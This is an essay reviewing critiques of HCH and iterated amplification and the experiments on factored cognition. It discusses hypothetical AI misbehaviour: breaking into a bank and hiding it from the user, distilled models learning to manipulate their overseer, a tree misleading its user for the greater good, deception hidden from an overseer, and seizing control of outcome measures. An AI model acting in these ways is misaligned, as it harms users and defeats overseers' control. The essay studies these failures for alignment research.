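Saunders argued elsewhere that this changes the reasons for trusting HCH. He imagined a research team, led by Alice, that writes down 100 million questions and, for each, the subquestions to ask and a short program to combine the replies. In a less extreme version, the team writes a manual, which Bob, a well-intentioned worker hired through a website, studies and applies. Bob is then a compressed form of a table too large to write out, though he can still recognise a question that contains a typing error. In both versions, the tree is safe only if Alice's team has worked out beforehand how to split questions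 safely, whereas people often picture H as Bob alone and expect the tree to be safe because he thinks in human ways. One reader pointed out that HCH had appealed to some people because it seemed to learn from people how to reason, so that researchers wouldn't have to foresee every problem. Saunders partly agreed. He said the team could make the table more tolerant of errors by adding misspelled versions of each question and a thousand different sanity checks, but would still need a way to correct any kind of reasoning that might go wrong.

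### The translator who sees only fragments

Wei Dai's objection to the low-bandwidth version starts with the example of translation. A bilingual person has learned from seeing many French sentences beside their English equivalents, but she can't write down what she learned as rules, and she can use it only when she reads a whole sentence. Suppose two characters in a French novel have always called each other *vous*, and during a quarrel one of them switches to *tu*. A translator who has read the scene can tell whether the switch shows tenderness or contempt and choose English words to match, but a copy who sees only the word *tu* can't tell which it is and can report only that the word means "you".

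In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that the same may be true of being helpful. ("Corrigible" here means, roughly, helpful to the user and willing to leave her in control.) When he tries to be helpful, he forms a picture of the person, uses it to interpret her request, and weighs the request against her values and her control over the outcome. He can't fully explain how he does this. If H does it only when she considers a whole request, copies who each see a few words will lose the ability. Dai expected them to be too literal and to miss ambiguities without realising it. If he asked such an AI to make him some money, it might break into his bank undetected, not knowing that this is against his morals.

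Christiano had already accepted that splitting tasks would make translation worse. He proposed to keep splitting them, which leaves an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, the tree may have no knowledge of French and no better option than a dictionary. But it could learn how to use dictionaries, databases and human translators, and store what it learned behind pointers. Dai replied that the original danger returns when the tree consults a human expert about what is helpful. If it asks about whole situations, it may expose the expert to an attack and then learn from her corrupted answers, but if it asks in fragments, her answers will lack the knowledge it needs.

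In the bank example, Christiano argued that an AI that breaks in because it has misjudged the user is incompetent, but it stops being cooperative only if, for example, it hides the break-in because it knows the user would object. He thought copies with small inputs might reliably avoid that sort of deliberate act, and that they could become good at understanding people later, as the tree grew. This makes the claim about cooperation easier to defend, but most of Dai's objection still applies to the assistant's ability, since it would still rob banks until it understood the user better.

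Dai also asked what H contributes when her inputs are so small. If researchers can train her to detect ambiguity by following explicit steps, Dai argued, she is a "human transistor", and they could program the steps into a computer. Christiano answered that a person can do far more with a small input than any hand-written rule. His more important reason was that amplification and distillation might turn a correct but impossibly slow procedure into a fast model. He agreed that a small set of simple responses couldn't reliably detect ambiguities at the start, but he hoped to find a set that would get better at it with amplification without becoming uncooperative. He called Dai's argument a "reasonable but not decisive objection".

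Christiano's best evidence that fragments can be enough comes from a game, quoted by Saunders, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One says that it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to identify the cat. Three informal rounds are little evidence. The debaters had also seen the whole picture, so they knew which ear to talk about, while the copies in a low-bandwidth tree would have to find the ear starting from individual pixels.

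In his exchange with Dai, Saunders said that copies who see a lot of information can be competent, but an attack can turn them against the user, while copies who see very little may be secure but unable to understand what she wants. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make the tree both competent and secure enough. He also warned that people could become overconfident by imagining high-bandwidth copies, who are easy to understand and seem likely to be able to do the work, and then counting Christiano's optimism as further evidence. Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work.

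## Whether well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole

Suppose that no attack ever reaches the tree, and that every copy of H means well and does her own step properly. H might still reject the answer at the top. The usual reason for expecting her to accept it is an argument by induction, which starts with one person and adds a level at a time:

1. H is faithful when she works alone.
2. If the copies H consults are faithful, H is still faithful when she uses their replies.
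3. A tree of any finite height is therefore faithful.

Each round of the training loop replaces the organised copies with a single new model, so the argument also requires that this model be as well-meaning as the copies it learned from.

Critics mostly don't dispute step 1, provided that H is well chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that he would be more or less content to see Christiano receive the keys to the universe, expecting him to hand them back. Yudkowsky disputes step 2.

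### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, takes its main example from the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole answers questions in Chinese, although the man inside understands none of them. Yudkowsky adds that if the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

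Yudkowsky argues that goodness can get lost in the same way. If many good people each operate one part of a Turing machine, their goodness doesn't make the program it runs good. Letting them write a different symbol now and then wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't understand the program can't tell which change would improve it. He used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had once described to him, in which people each live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and nobody sees the whole.

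Hubinger's proofs of HCH's power use a similar construction, in which copies of H run a Turing machine one square at a time. The machine could be designing a weapon without any copy seeing more than the machine's current state and a few symbols.

Christiano accepted the counterexample but replied that his argument had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from optimisation that selects for something harmful. For example, if H asks for a thousand investment plans and picks the most convincing, she selects for persuasiveness, whether or not the plan is good. Christiano wants to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. Step 2 then becomes a narrower claim about how H combines the replies.

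One commenter said there was obviously pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary employees don't always serve their employers. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure but hadn't claimed to have done so. He named three sources of it he was still struggling with: people in the tree optimising deliberately to keep up with competitors, ideas that spread because they are good at spreading, and harmful plans that H herself sometimes forms.

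Another commenter thought this was just "passing the alignment buck" to the method of combining the copies' work. If every copy in a tree search does her part, the result depends on the search and on how it scores the options, and the copies' good intentions hardly matter. Christiano replied that amplification reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of judging one securely. That is progress only if the copies can also divide the judging among themselves.

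This problem doesn't depend on imperfect copies or faulty training, so it applies to ideal HCH as well as to any trained imitation of it. Yudkowsky's example shows that step 2 is false as a general rule. Christiano replaces that step with a goal that nobody has shown how to reach.

### Whether small steps add up to understanding

Yudkowsky also asked how any number of copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stops. This method trains neural networks using information about how the error curves, without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose the example because no everyday comparison explains it well enough to use in a design. He suspected that the copies could succeed only by running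 an intelligent program they didn't understand, as an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine might.

A commenter tried to find out how long each copy would need. He accepted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each might safely match one scientist working for a year, because a week is long enough to absorb what the others have learned. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined working time would be almost 10,000 times as long.

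Christiano said that the scientists would have to divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B, one person could know A and another B. He granted that some hypotheses may be too opaque to divide, and that one of them might contain a hidden optimiser. But an optimiser trying to subvert the tree has to think about how to do it, so copies who can divide the work of understanding its thoughts could catch it. This argument depends on the property Christiano calls universality, which nobody has proved for a tree of people.

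Yudkowsky also questioned how a tree of copies could check whether it was improving. AlphaGo can check its search against who wins the game, but the tree has only H's opinion. If a Go program's moves stop improving after a certain amount of computation, training a second program to imitate them won't produce better moves. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting H think for as long as she likes, but he thinks that people, even when thinking in short stretches, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

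Christiano proposed settling the matter by experiment. He thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up such tasks, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, he answered "I think not" and said he was happy with the progress, though it was much slower than he had hoped.

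### Exact and approximate copies

Yudkowsky was most interested in the proposal's use of imitation. Suppose a developer trains a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. She can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem, because its outputs have only the properties that the person's outputs would have.

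But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them at the task. It is easier to build a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a famous Japanese player, than one whose moves a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to imitate a person exactly would already be very powerful, and that its developer would need some other reason to trust it.

If the copies are only approximate, whether they can be trusted depends on how they differ from H. Yudkowsky would trust an imitation that was exactly like Christiano except for an IQ five points lower, but he wouldn't trust one merely because people couldn't tell it from a human, since it might do any harm that people can't detect.

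Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation and proposed two safeguards. The first, informed oversight, uses a more capable overseer with access to the model's reasoning to detect harmful side effects. The second is a set of techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He hoped that with both in place, a poor imitation might make many mistakes but still not work against its user.

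He had earlier suggested training a million predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and testing them wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated the cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor moves one millionth of its probability from H's real answers to harmful ones. Each real answer is then slightly less likely under the dishonest predictor than under an honest one. After a million checks, the evidence against the dishonest predictor is only

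(1 / 0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to 1.

Seven million checks give a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. Since some of a million predictors would gain an advantage by luck, Yudkowsky thought the developer would need 14 million checks. If each check takes a person a day, they would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano had already become pessimistic about large groups of predictors, though he guessed that clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of checks.

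The objection about imitation applies fully to any system a developer could train, but not to HCH as an ideal, which is defined as having perfect copies. For trained systems, Christiano's answer depends on two safeguards that he called hard problems.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned system unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano considered the difficulties legitimate, but thought that other approaches would face most of them too. The disagreement continued after this exchange. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thinks Christiano's proposals obscure the core difficulty of alignment, while he isn't convinced that there is a deep core difficulty.

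### What each round has to preserve

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked what property the induction is supposed to preserve from one level to the next. His *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) argues that almost every aligned system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, may be harmless only because it can't influence which messages people send.

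Let Tₙ be the tasks that model Aₙ works on and Pₙ the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee this:

If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But developers want Aₙ₊₁ because it can do new tasks, Tₙ₊₁, with new powers, Pₙ₊₁, and the guarantee covers neither. One of Armstrong's readers illustrated the gap with an AI that starts at one watt and uses ten times as much power after each round. For most of the first ten rounds, nobody would notice a problem. After the tenth it uses 10 gigawatts, and nine rounds later it needs more than fifty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

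Christiano later confirmed that he meant a stronger property. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses more powerful agents in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to preserve it in their successors. Armstrong agreed that this property would carry over from round to round, but found it much less intuitive that any person or model has it. He expected any definition of alignment either to fail to carry over, to be too narrow, or to already contain everything people want from an AI, in which case the induction would add nothing.

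A commenter suggested a definition that might avoid all three, in which an agent wants to help people, knows that it doesn't know how, and keeps asking them. Wei Dai made a similar reply to Armstrong's original critique. He understood Christiano to want each round to preserve corrigibility (being helpful while leaving the user in control), which may tolerate more errors than a complete set of values. Dai warned that this advantage might be illusory. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* develops his doubt, and Christiano later awarded $5,000 for it (*Prize for probable problems*).

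A property that usually carries over from one round to the next can still disappear after enough rounds. Another of Armstrong's readers supposed that each round preserves it with probability 99.9%. If the failures are independent, the chance that it survives is about 90% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000. Smaller rounds would make each new model easier to check, but reaching the same ability would take more of them.

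Armstrong also described how a harmful goal could arise without anyone wanting it. In one case, H asks several copies of Aₙ for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation then produces a model that is quick to find plans H will like. After a few more rounds, the model may be expert at manipulating her, and the only help she has in noticing this is that same model. In another case, H distrusts the people who will supervise later models, so she uses her copies of Aₙ to steer those people, and the next model learns from her example to manipulate people.

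These two cases are mainly about the training loop. Ideal HCH has no later rounds, and H has little reason to manipulate the people above her when they are copies of herself. But choosing the first plan she likes would still favour plans that appeal to her, and the copies who summarise the facts for her could push her towards a decision without saying anything false. Armstrong's point about power also applies to ideal HCH, because H's record of good behaviour comes from a life in which she never had a billion assistants.

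### The missing model of H

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that philosophers and researchers didn't yet understand reasoning well enough to analyse some parts of the scheme mathematically. Her *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* (2017) says there is no current model of agents under which something like HCH would work. Such a model would have to describe a reasoner with limited computing power whose judgment improves when she consults copies of herself. Researchers would then have to show that people fit the model, which Taylor also expected to be hard. Until then, the scheme rests on arguments that each part might plausibly work, and she thought these gave researchers little to build on.

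The mathematical models of HCH don't fill this gap. Hubinger models H as a program that follows a strategy without error. Demski compares HCH with logical induction but gives no theorem that H should trust a larger tree more than a smaller one.

Christiano didn't expect to need a full model of human reasoning. He hoped to define how much optimisation a process does, then support the scheme with plausible assumptions about people, backed by very good evidence. He pointed out that he happily uses a toaster without a philosophical understanding of the engineer who designed it. A commenter replied that people trust toasters from long experience, and nobody has comparable experience of meta-execution. Meta-execution also discards whatever H learns but can't write down, so good short-term results may be weak evidence of where a long deliberation will end.

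Taylor's objection shows that no theory supports confidence in the HCH ideal, though it doesn't show that HCH would fail. Confidence in a system trained to imitate HCH would have to rest on confidence in HCH itself. Experiments on small trees can provide some of the missing evidence, but not about deliberations much longer than anyone can run.

### When H would rather answer another question

Joe Collman's objection assumes that the induction succeeds completely. As Shimi's example of the cancer cure showed, an altruistic H may ignore the question and give whatever reply would do the most good. She can draw on the resources of the whole tree, so the right piece of information could be enormously valuable, and it will rarely relate to the question. In a more contrived version, someone asks for the capital of France, and H knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply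 will doom it. A well-meaning H would reply "42", and a faithful HCH would do the same.

So a faithful tree may not do what its user asks. It might even mislead the user, if H believed there was too little time to persuade him honestly. Copies inside the tree may not do what other copies ask, either. Every copy shares H's values, so one who receives 3 × 5019 could decide that something else matters more, leaving the copy above her with no product to add.

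A philosophy student who had written a paper on the scheme replied that, for a first system, he would be satisfied with a meek research assistant that works on whatever people give it. His critic answered that the reason to trust the system was that it imitates H. If it sticks to the task when H wouldn't, it is no longer imitating her, and people need a new reason to trust it. A program could reject off-topic replies, but an H who had to convey "42" would look for a permitted way to say it.

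The argument applies most strongly to HCH as an ideal, because ideal copies have all of H's reasons as well as her habits. A model trained on thousands of ordinary examples in which H answered might go on answering. Those examples are weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes are far higher than in training. The stakes could rise suddenly if someone asked it how to finish building a powerful AI.

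### A plan that doesn't need HCH to be good

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The AXRP podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team meant to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Armstrong had allowed for something similar five years earlier, writing that a modestly amplified H might be better than an unaided one at working out what people value.

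In the discussion of the announcement under *linkpost introducing superalignment* (2023), Christiano commented that Leike's method "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH", and a reader asked Leike what Christiano meant. Leike uses recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of more capable models. Christiano noted that his own method and Leike's both split up tasks and train smarter models in rounds, but that Leike's argument for safety relies on claims about "offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents".

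Leike wasn't entirely sure what Christiano meant, but he understood the contest as one in which a capable AI tries to get harmful code past a motivated supervisor, who has a similarly capable AI to help her. If the supervisor's side can reliably win, nobody has to show that an enormous tree of people would reach wise conclusions. The plan then depends on the helper telling her about every problem it knows of.

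The same reader asked Christiano for positive arguments that HCH would be good, given how unreliable human reasoning seems even among professionals. Christiano did not answer, but he did describe how he still differed from Leike on what the supervisor should judge. He prefers that she evaluate a proposed action before anyone carries it out, though she may then reject good actions whose benefits only the AI understands. Letting her judge by results avoids this problem, but it gives a capable AI a reason to seize control of whatever measures the results. He thought neither problem was large yet, and expected the risk of the AI seizing control to grow.

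## Experiments with people who each see a small part of a problem

Christiano wants HCH to give the answer a person would reach after long thought, but each copy in the tree thinks only briefly. The scheme therefore needs many people with a little time each to do as well as one person with a lot of time. In a 2021 discussion among alignment researchers, one participant asked where this idea had come from and saw no reason to expect it to be true.

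Another participant answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer could consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. Many copies could divide the work. Some would each check one feature of one neighbourhood, others would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and the rest would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until only one was left.

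Searching 300 cities, with 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features to check per neighbourhood, would take 180,000 checks, 9,000 overall judgments and 8,999 comparisons. If each took ten minutes, one person would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work. The copies, working in parallel, would finish in under three hours, because the pairwise comparisons take only 14 rounds.

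The sceptic replied that this simply assumes that problems can be divided into separate parts, and the defender agreed. A copy can check how safe a neighbourhood is without knowing what its houses cost, but many problems can't be divided so neatly. Christiano confirmed that he hoped the tree would resemble a person thinking for a long time, and added, "We don't know if all will go well." He also thought it unclear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years. People tend to assume that she would keep her values, but this isn't guaranteed for HCH or for someone who really lived that long.

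Another participant suggested a weaker claim, that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as one expert. The sceptic found this clearer, because the phrase "a human thinking for a long time" suggests that the tree works like a single mind. The weaker claim is also easier to test with people.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought (2018) studied whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" can answer difficult questions. Its relay experiment ran from September to November 2018 and used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left, and the next player continued from the notes and code. This went on until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

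In its December report, Ought (2018) counted 98 players, who made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles in about 47 hours. Twenty-five of the puzzles had at least five attempts, and the players solved four.

Ought had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 40 puzzles the same people would have solved alone. The organisers expected a single player to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relays spent about 70 minutes per puzzle on average, so many relays may have ended before one person working alone would have finished. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles in any amount of time. Without a rigorous comparison, the organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

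The individual puzzles are more informative than the total. On one called Prize Strings, players quickly built on earlier work and solved it. On another, 13 attempts produced a number that was wrong by only 0.00000001. The 41 players in the longest relay made a lot of progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player got furthest when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which doesn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

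A simple formula shows why this matters. If each worker has t minutes and needs r minutes to catch up, n workers do

n(t − r)

minutes of new work. With ten-minute turns and eight minutes of reading, 41 players do 82 minutes of new work between them. If the reading takes ten minutes, they do none, and neither would a million players.

A tree should keep r small, because H reads only her own question. But someone has to write questions that make sense without the rest of the problem. The relay didn't require this, because every player could read the original puzzle and everything the others had written. It tested whether people can hand over a half-finished problem, which is only part of what HCH needs.

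### Reading questions in ninety seconds

Ought tested trees more directly with Mosaic, a web app that shows each participant one workspace at a time. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions, each workspace had a time limit of about 90 seconds.

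Ought estimated that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or 6 to 24 times as long. Again there was no control group. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, and Ought gave no success rate. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and it judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also warned that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hard part of the problem.

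Participants found working under the time limit frantic, so Ought began to limit how much text a workspace could take in and send out, for instance to 400 characters. To save time, it also introduced "oracles", people with full background knowledge and no budget limit who answer the subquestions that seem least informative. Oracles let a group reach the interesting parts of a tree within an hour, but the experiment then doesn't test whether the group could have handled the other parts, and it relies on the organisers to know which parts those are.

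### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing the work of producing an answer to dividing the work of checking one. By October, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week in total on its experiments. Ought (2020) reported the main result in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about the film, such as that it takes a progressive stance on gender relations. She had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. She argued for it even if she thought it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold, without seeing the review or the whole argument.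 Judges were limited in how much text they saw rather than in time, typically to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal.

At least four judges rated each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. To set a baseline, Ought showed some judges the claim alone. They guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they had no useful prior knowledge of the films.

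| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are favourable because Ought chose how to combine the judgments after seeing them, separately for each row. Two other settings it reported for the last row gave 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step and on average leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

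Ought concluded that the method can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle. It also said the results don't show whether the last two rows really differ. So the experiment gives some evidence that quotations help judges, but almost none that dividing an argument into more steps helps further. Some judges in the last row could also read more text than those in the row above. No group read the whole argument or the whole review under the same conditions, so the experiment can't measure how much the division hurt the judges' performance either.

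The mistakes show how seeing only a small part of a review can mislead. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe high-school students. But he meant immature adults, as other parts of the review made clear (one character is a college graduate). The second expert couldn't fit those scattered clues into a short quotation. In another case, four subclaims about a film banned in China seemed to establish that Ebert was glad its political message had spread. He was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out that the evidence was missing, because a rebuttal could contain only Ebert's words.

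True claims failed for a similar reason. A review may praise a film over two paragraphs of description without stating the praise in any single sentence, much as Dai's translator needs the whole scene to interpret a single *tu*. Ought proposed letting rebutters write explanations and using larger trees with simpler steps, but hadn't tested either.

### The comparison with companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the relay's result was predictable from ordinary working life. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and honestly try to help, but their organisations still perform badly because good coordination and clean boundaries between people's work are scarce. He presented this as a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions.

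Wentworth's main example is a business owner drafting a contract with a lawyer. She doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the pair. He says the same of product designers and engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he sees no good general solution. The problem matters for AI because a person who supervises a more knowledgeable model is in the owner's position.

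He also repeated a relay player's account that the shared notes were mostly useless until one person ignored them and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. That may have happened, but the players on Prize Strings did build on one another's work.

Wei Dai objected that employees, unlike the copies in HCH, have different interests. Economic theories attribute most of firms' inefficiency to those differences. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems.

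Another commenter said that during the pandemic his housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough, even though they trusted one another. Most of the negotiation stopped after they switched to charging $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The difficulty had been finding out how much one person's choice burdened the others. Dai replied that HCH could work out such things because it has unlimited free labour. This is a fair defence of the ideal tree, but a system with a budget would have to use some of it on that labour.

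Another reply was that one model can fill every position in a tree, so its developers have to establish a good way of working together only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth agreed but said that anyone who relies on this argument should be designing such methods and testing them on people now. The relay results support his view, because players typically needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and prepare the next turn.

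Someone else pointed out that nearly all startups worth more than $100 million have over 100 employees, so large groups must be able to divide work. Wentworth replied that companies may hire because they have become valuable, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also said the relevant question is whether a group can succeed when none of its members does a large part of the work. Employees can spend months learning about a project, while a copy has only fifteen minutes.

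An engineer commented that, in his experience, ten people could design a better device than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to one another. For example, a problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and someone had to know enough about both to notice. He expected the same project to fail if 100 people each had a tenth of the time. His objection is harder to answer than the one about bureaucracy, because it would apply even to copies who agreed about everything.

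### Splitting tasks between people and models

More recent studies give part of the work to a model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and GPT-5-mini could do better together than either alone. They cite Sandoval and Rushing (2025) on factored cognition and describe a proposal in which people answer subtasks in separate workspaces and an AI learns to reproduce and extend their reasoning.

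In their own version, the model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them, and referred any subtask where its confidence was below 80% to people recruited online. It then assembled the final answer. The participants could see the full list of subtasks, so they had much more context than a copy in HCH. In the control conditions, other participants answered the same questions unaided and the model answered them alone.

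On the questions where the model was least confident, splitting them into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for fact-finding, but lowered it by 41.7 for graduate-level science. These groups are small, since the whole test set had only 122 questions from eight sources. For the long texts, people received 0.5% of the subtasks, so their answers can't explain much of the improvement.

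Splitting the task did not improve the detection of deception. Xu and colleagues found that the model had divided up the surface content of a conversation, for example into questions about gardening advice, and had created no subtask for checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Every subtask could therefore be answered correctly without addressing the original question.

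Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered. The model, Gemini, could also divide unresolved subtasks further. The study used 3,957 questions and 416 raters across all its conditions, and took the most common answer among three raters. Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with subtasks. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the results look roughly like this:

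| Raters | Correct where Gemini alone was wrong (365 questions) | Correct where Gemini alone was right (635 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| With subtasks | 79 | 566 | 645 |

The raters became more accurate overall, but they corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is a supervisor's job. This may be partly because people had little left to answer. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks beforehand, and most sessions had none left blank. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the difference.

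Neither study isolates the effect of splitting a question among people who each see only part of it. Both are better evidence about a likely use of the idea, in which a model writes the subquestions and a person reviews its answers. The person then sees only what the model produces, which can omit an important question.

### From a few steps to very large trees

One of Wentworth's critics noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, a model approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, who could use methods that no company can. Wentworth replied that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any failing method by supposing it starts to work at some enormous size. The experiments with people can't settle this, because the longest relay had 41 players and the film arguments had two levels.

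Small experiments can still measure quantities that matter at larger sizes, such as r in the relay. Another is how often judges pass a sound step. Suppose every claim in a film argument has three subclaims. The argument then has four steps, and if each sound step passes 80% of the time, independently, a sound argument passes with probability

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

which is close to the 10 in 24 that Ought observed. Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would be more reliable. Under the same assumptions, they would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and each sound step would have to pass 99.3% of the time just to keep the overall rate at 41%. Deeper arguments could have simpler steps, and people might judge those far more accurately. The film experiment doesn't show whether they would, since it found no clear difference between one level and two.

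As in Hubinger's proofs, a problem's size is much less of an obstacle when someone already has a procedure for solving it. Such a procedure exists for evaluating expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation, but nobody has a comparable one for reading a film review. Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, used the question-answering program Affable to evaluate two small lambda calculus expressions. Ought reports that his saved answers were then enough to evaluate every other expression automatically.

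Wentworth and his critic also imagined trees made of copies of themselves. Wentworth expected most of his copies to refuse to take part, though he thought a small team of them would do well. The critic thought a coalition of his own copies would do far better than he could alone if they had time to practise a method. Experimenters could test part of this guess by giving a practised team the same problems as equally able people working alone, first with a few team members and then with many. None of these experiments made that comparison.

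## Training a model on answers assembled from its own copies

The trees of people stayed small because every copy was a person with about an hour to work. A model can replace most of those people, and its developers can then train it on the tree's answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested this loop, which they call iterated amplification, on small problems with known answers.

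### The training loop

H supervises a model, X. Training consists of four steps:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion. A copy of X answers it, and H uses the reply to write the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, she answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict what H asks and how she combines the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of X.
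4. X learns to give these combined answers directly, without any subquestions.

All four steps run at the same time. H′ saves H a lot of work but needs a steady supply of new sessions, because H has to respond to different replies as X improves.

At first X's replies are random, so H gives good answers only to questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X's replies to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next.

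### How the loop approaches HCH

If training were perfect, after one round X would answer as H does alone. After two rounds it would answer as H does when she consults copies who work alone, and after n rounds it would reproduce a tree with n levels. Once further rounds change nothing, X answers every question as H would while consulting X, which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching this limit would take infinite training data, model size and training time.

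Any real X falls short of the limit. It imitates the combined answers imperfectly, H′ is not exactly H, and the practice questions may leave out subquestions that H needs. The mistakes also accumulate, because X's wrong replies go into the answers that X learns from next. Suppose H needs two replies from X for each question, and X fails to reproduce a combined answer with probability δ. Ignoring H′'s mistakes, the error rate at level n is

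eₙ ≤ 2eₙ₋₁ + δ, which gives eₙ ≤ (2ⁿ − 1)δ.

With δ = 1%, up to 31% of answers could be wrong at level five, and from level seven onward the formula gives no guarantee. These figures describe the worst case, and an H who checks the replies could do much better.

X might also give HCH's answers in training for reasons of its own and behave differently later. Hubinger therefore suggests that H, helped by copies of X, inspect X for deception whenever its training target changes. This overseer is at least as strong as every system X has learned to imitate. But X may become stronger than those systems by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and it might be able to hide deception even from an overseer stronger than itself.

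### Learning algorithms without the answers

In the 2018 experiments, H was a hand-written program that knew how to split each kind of question:

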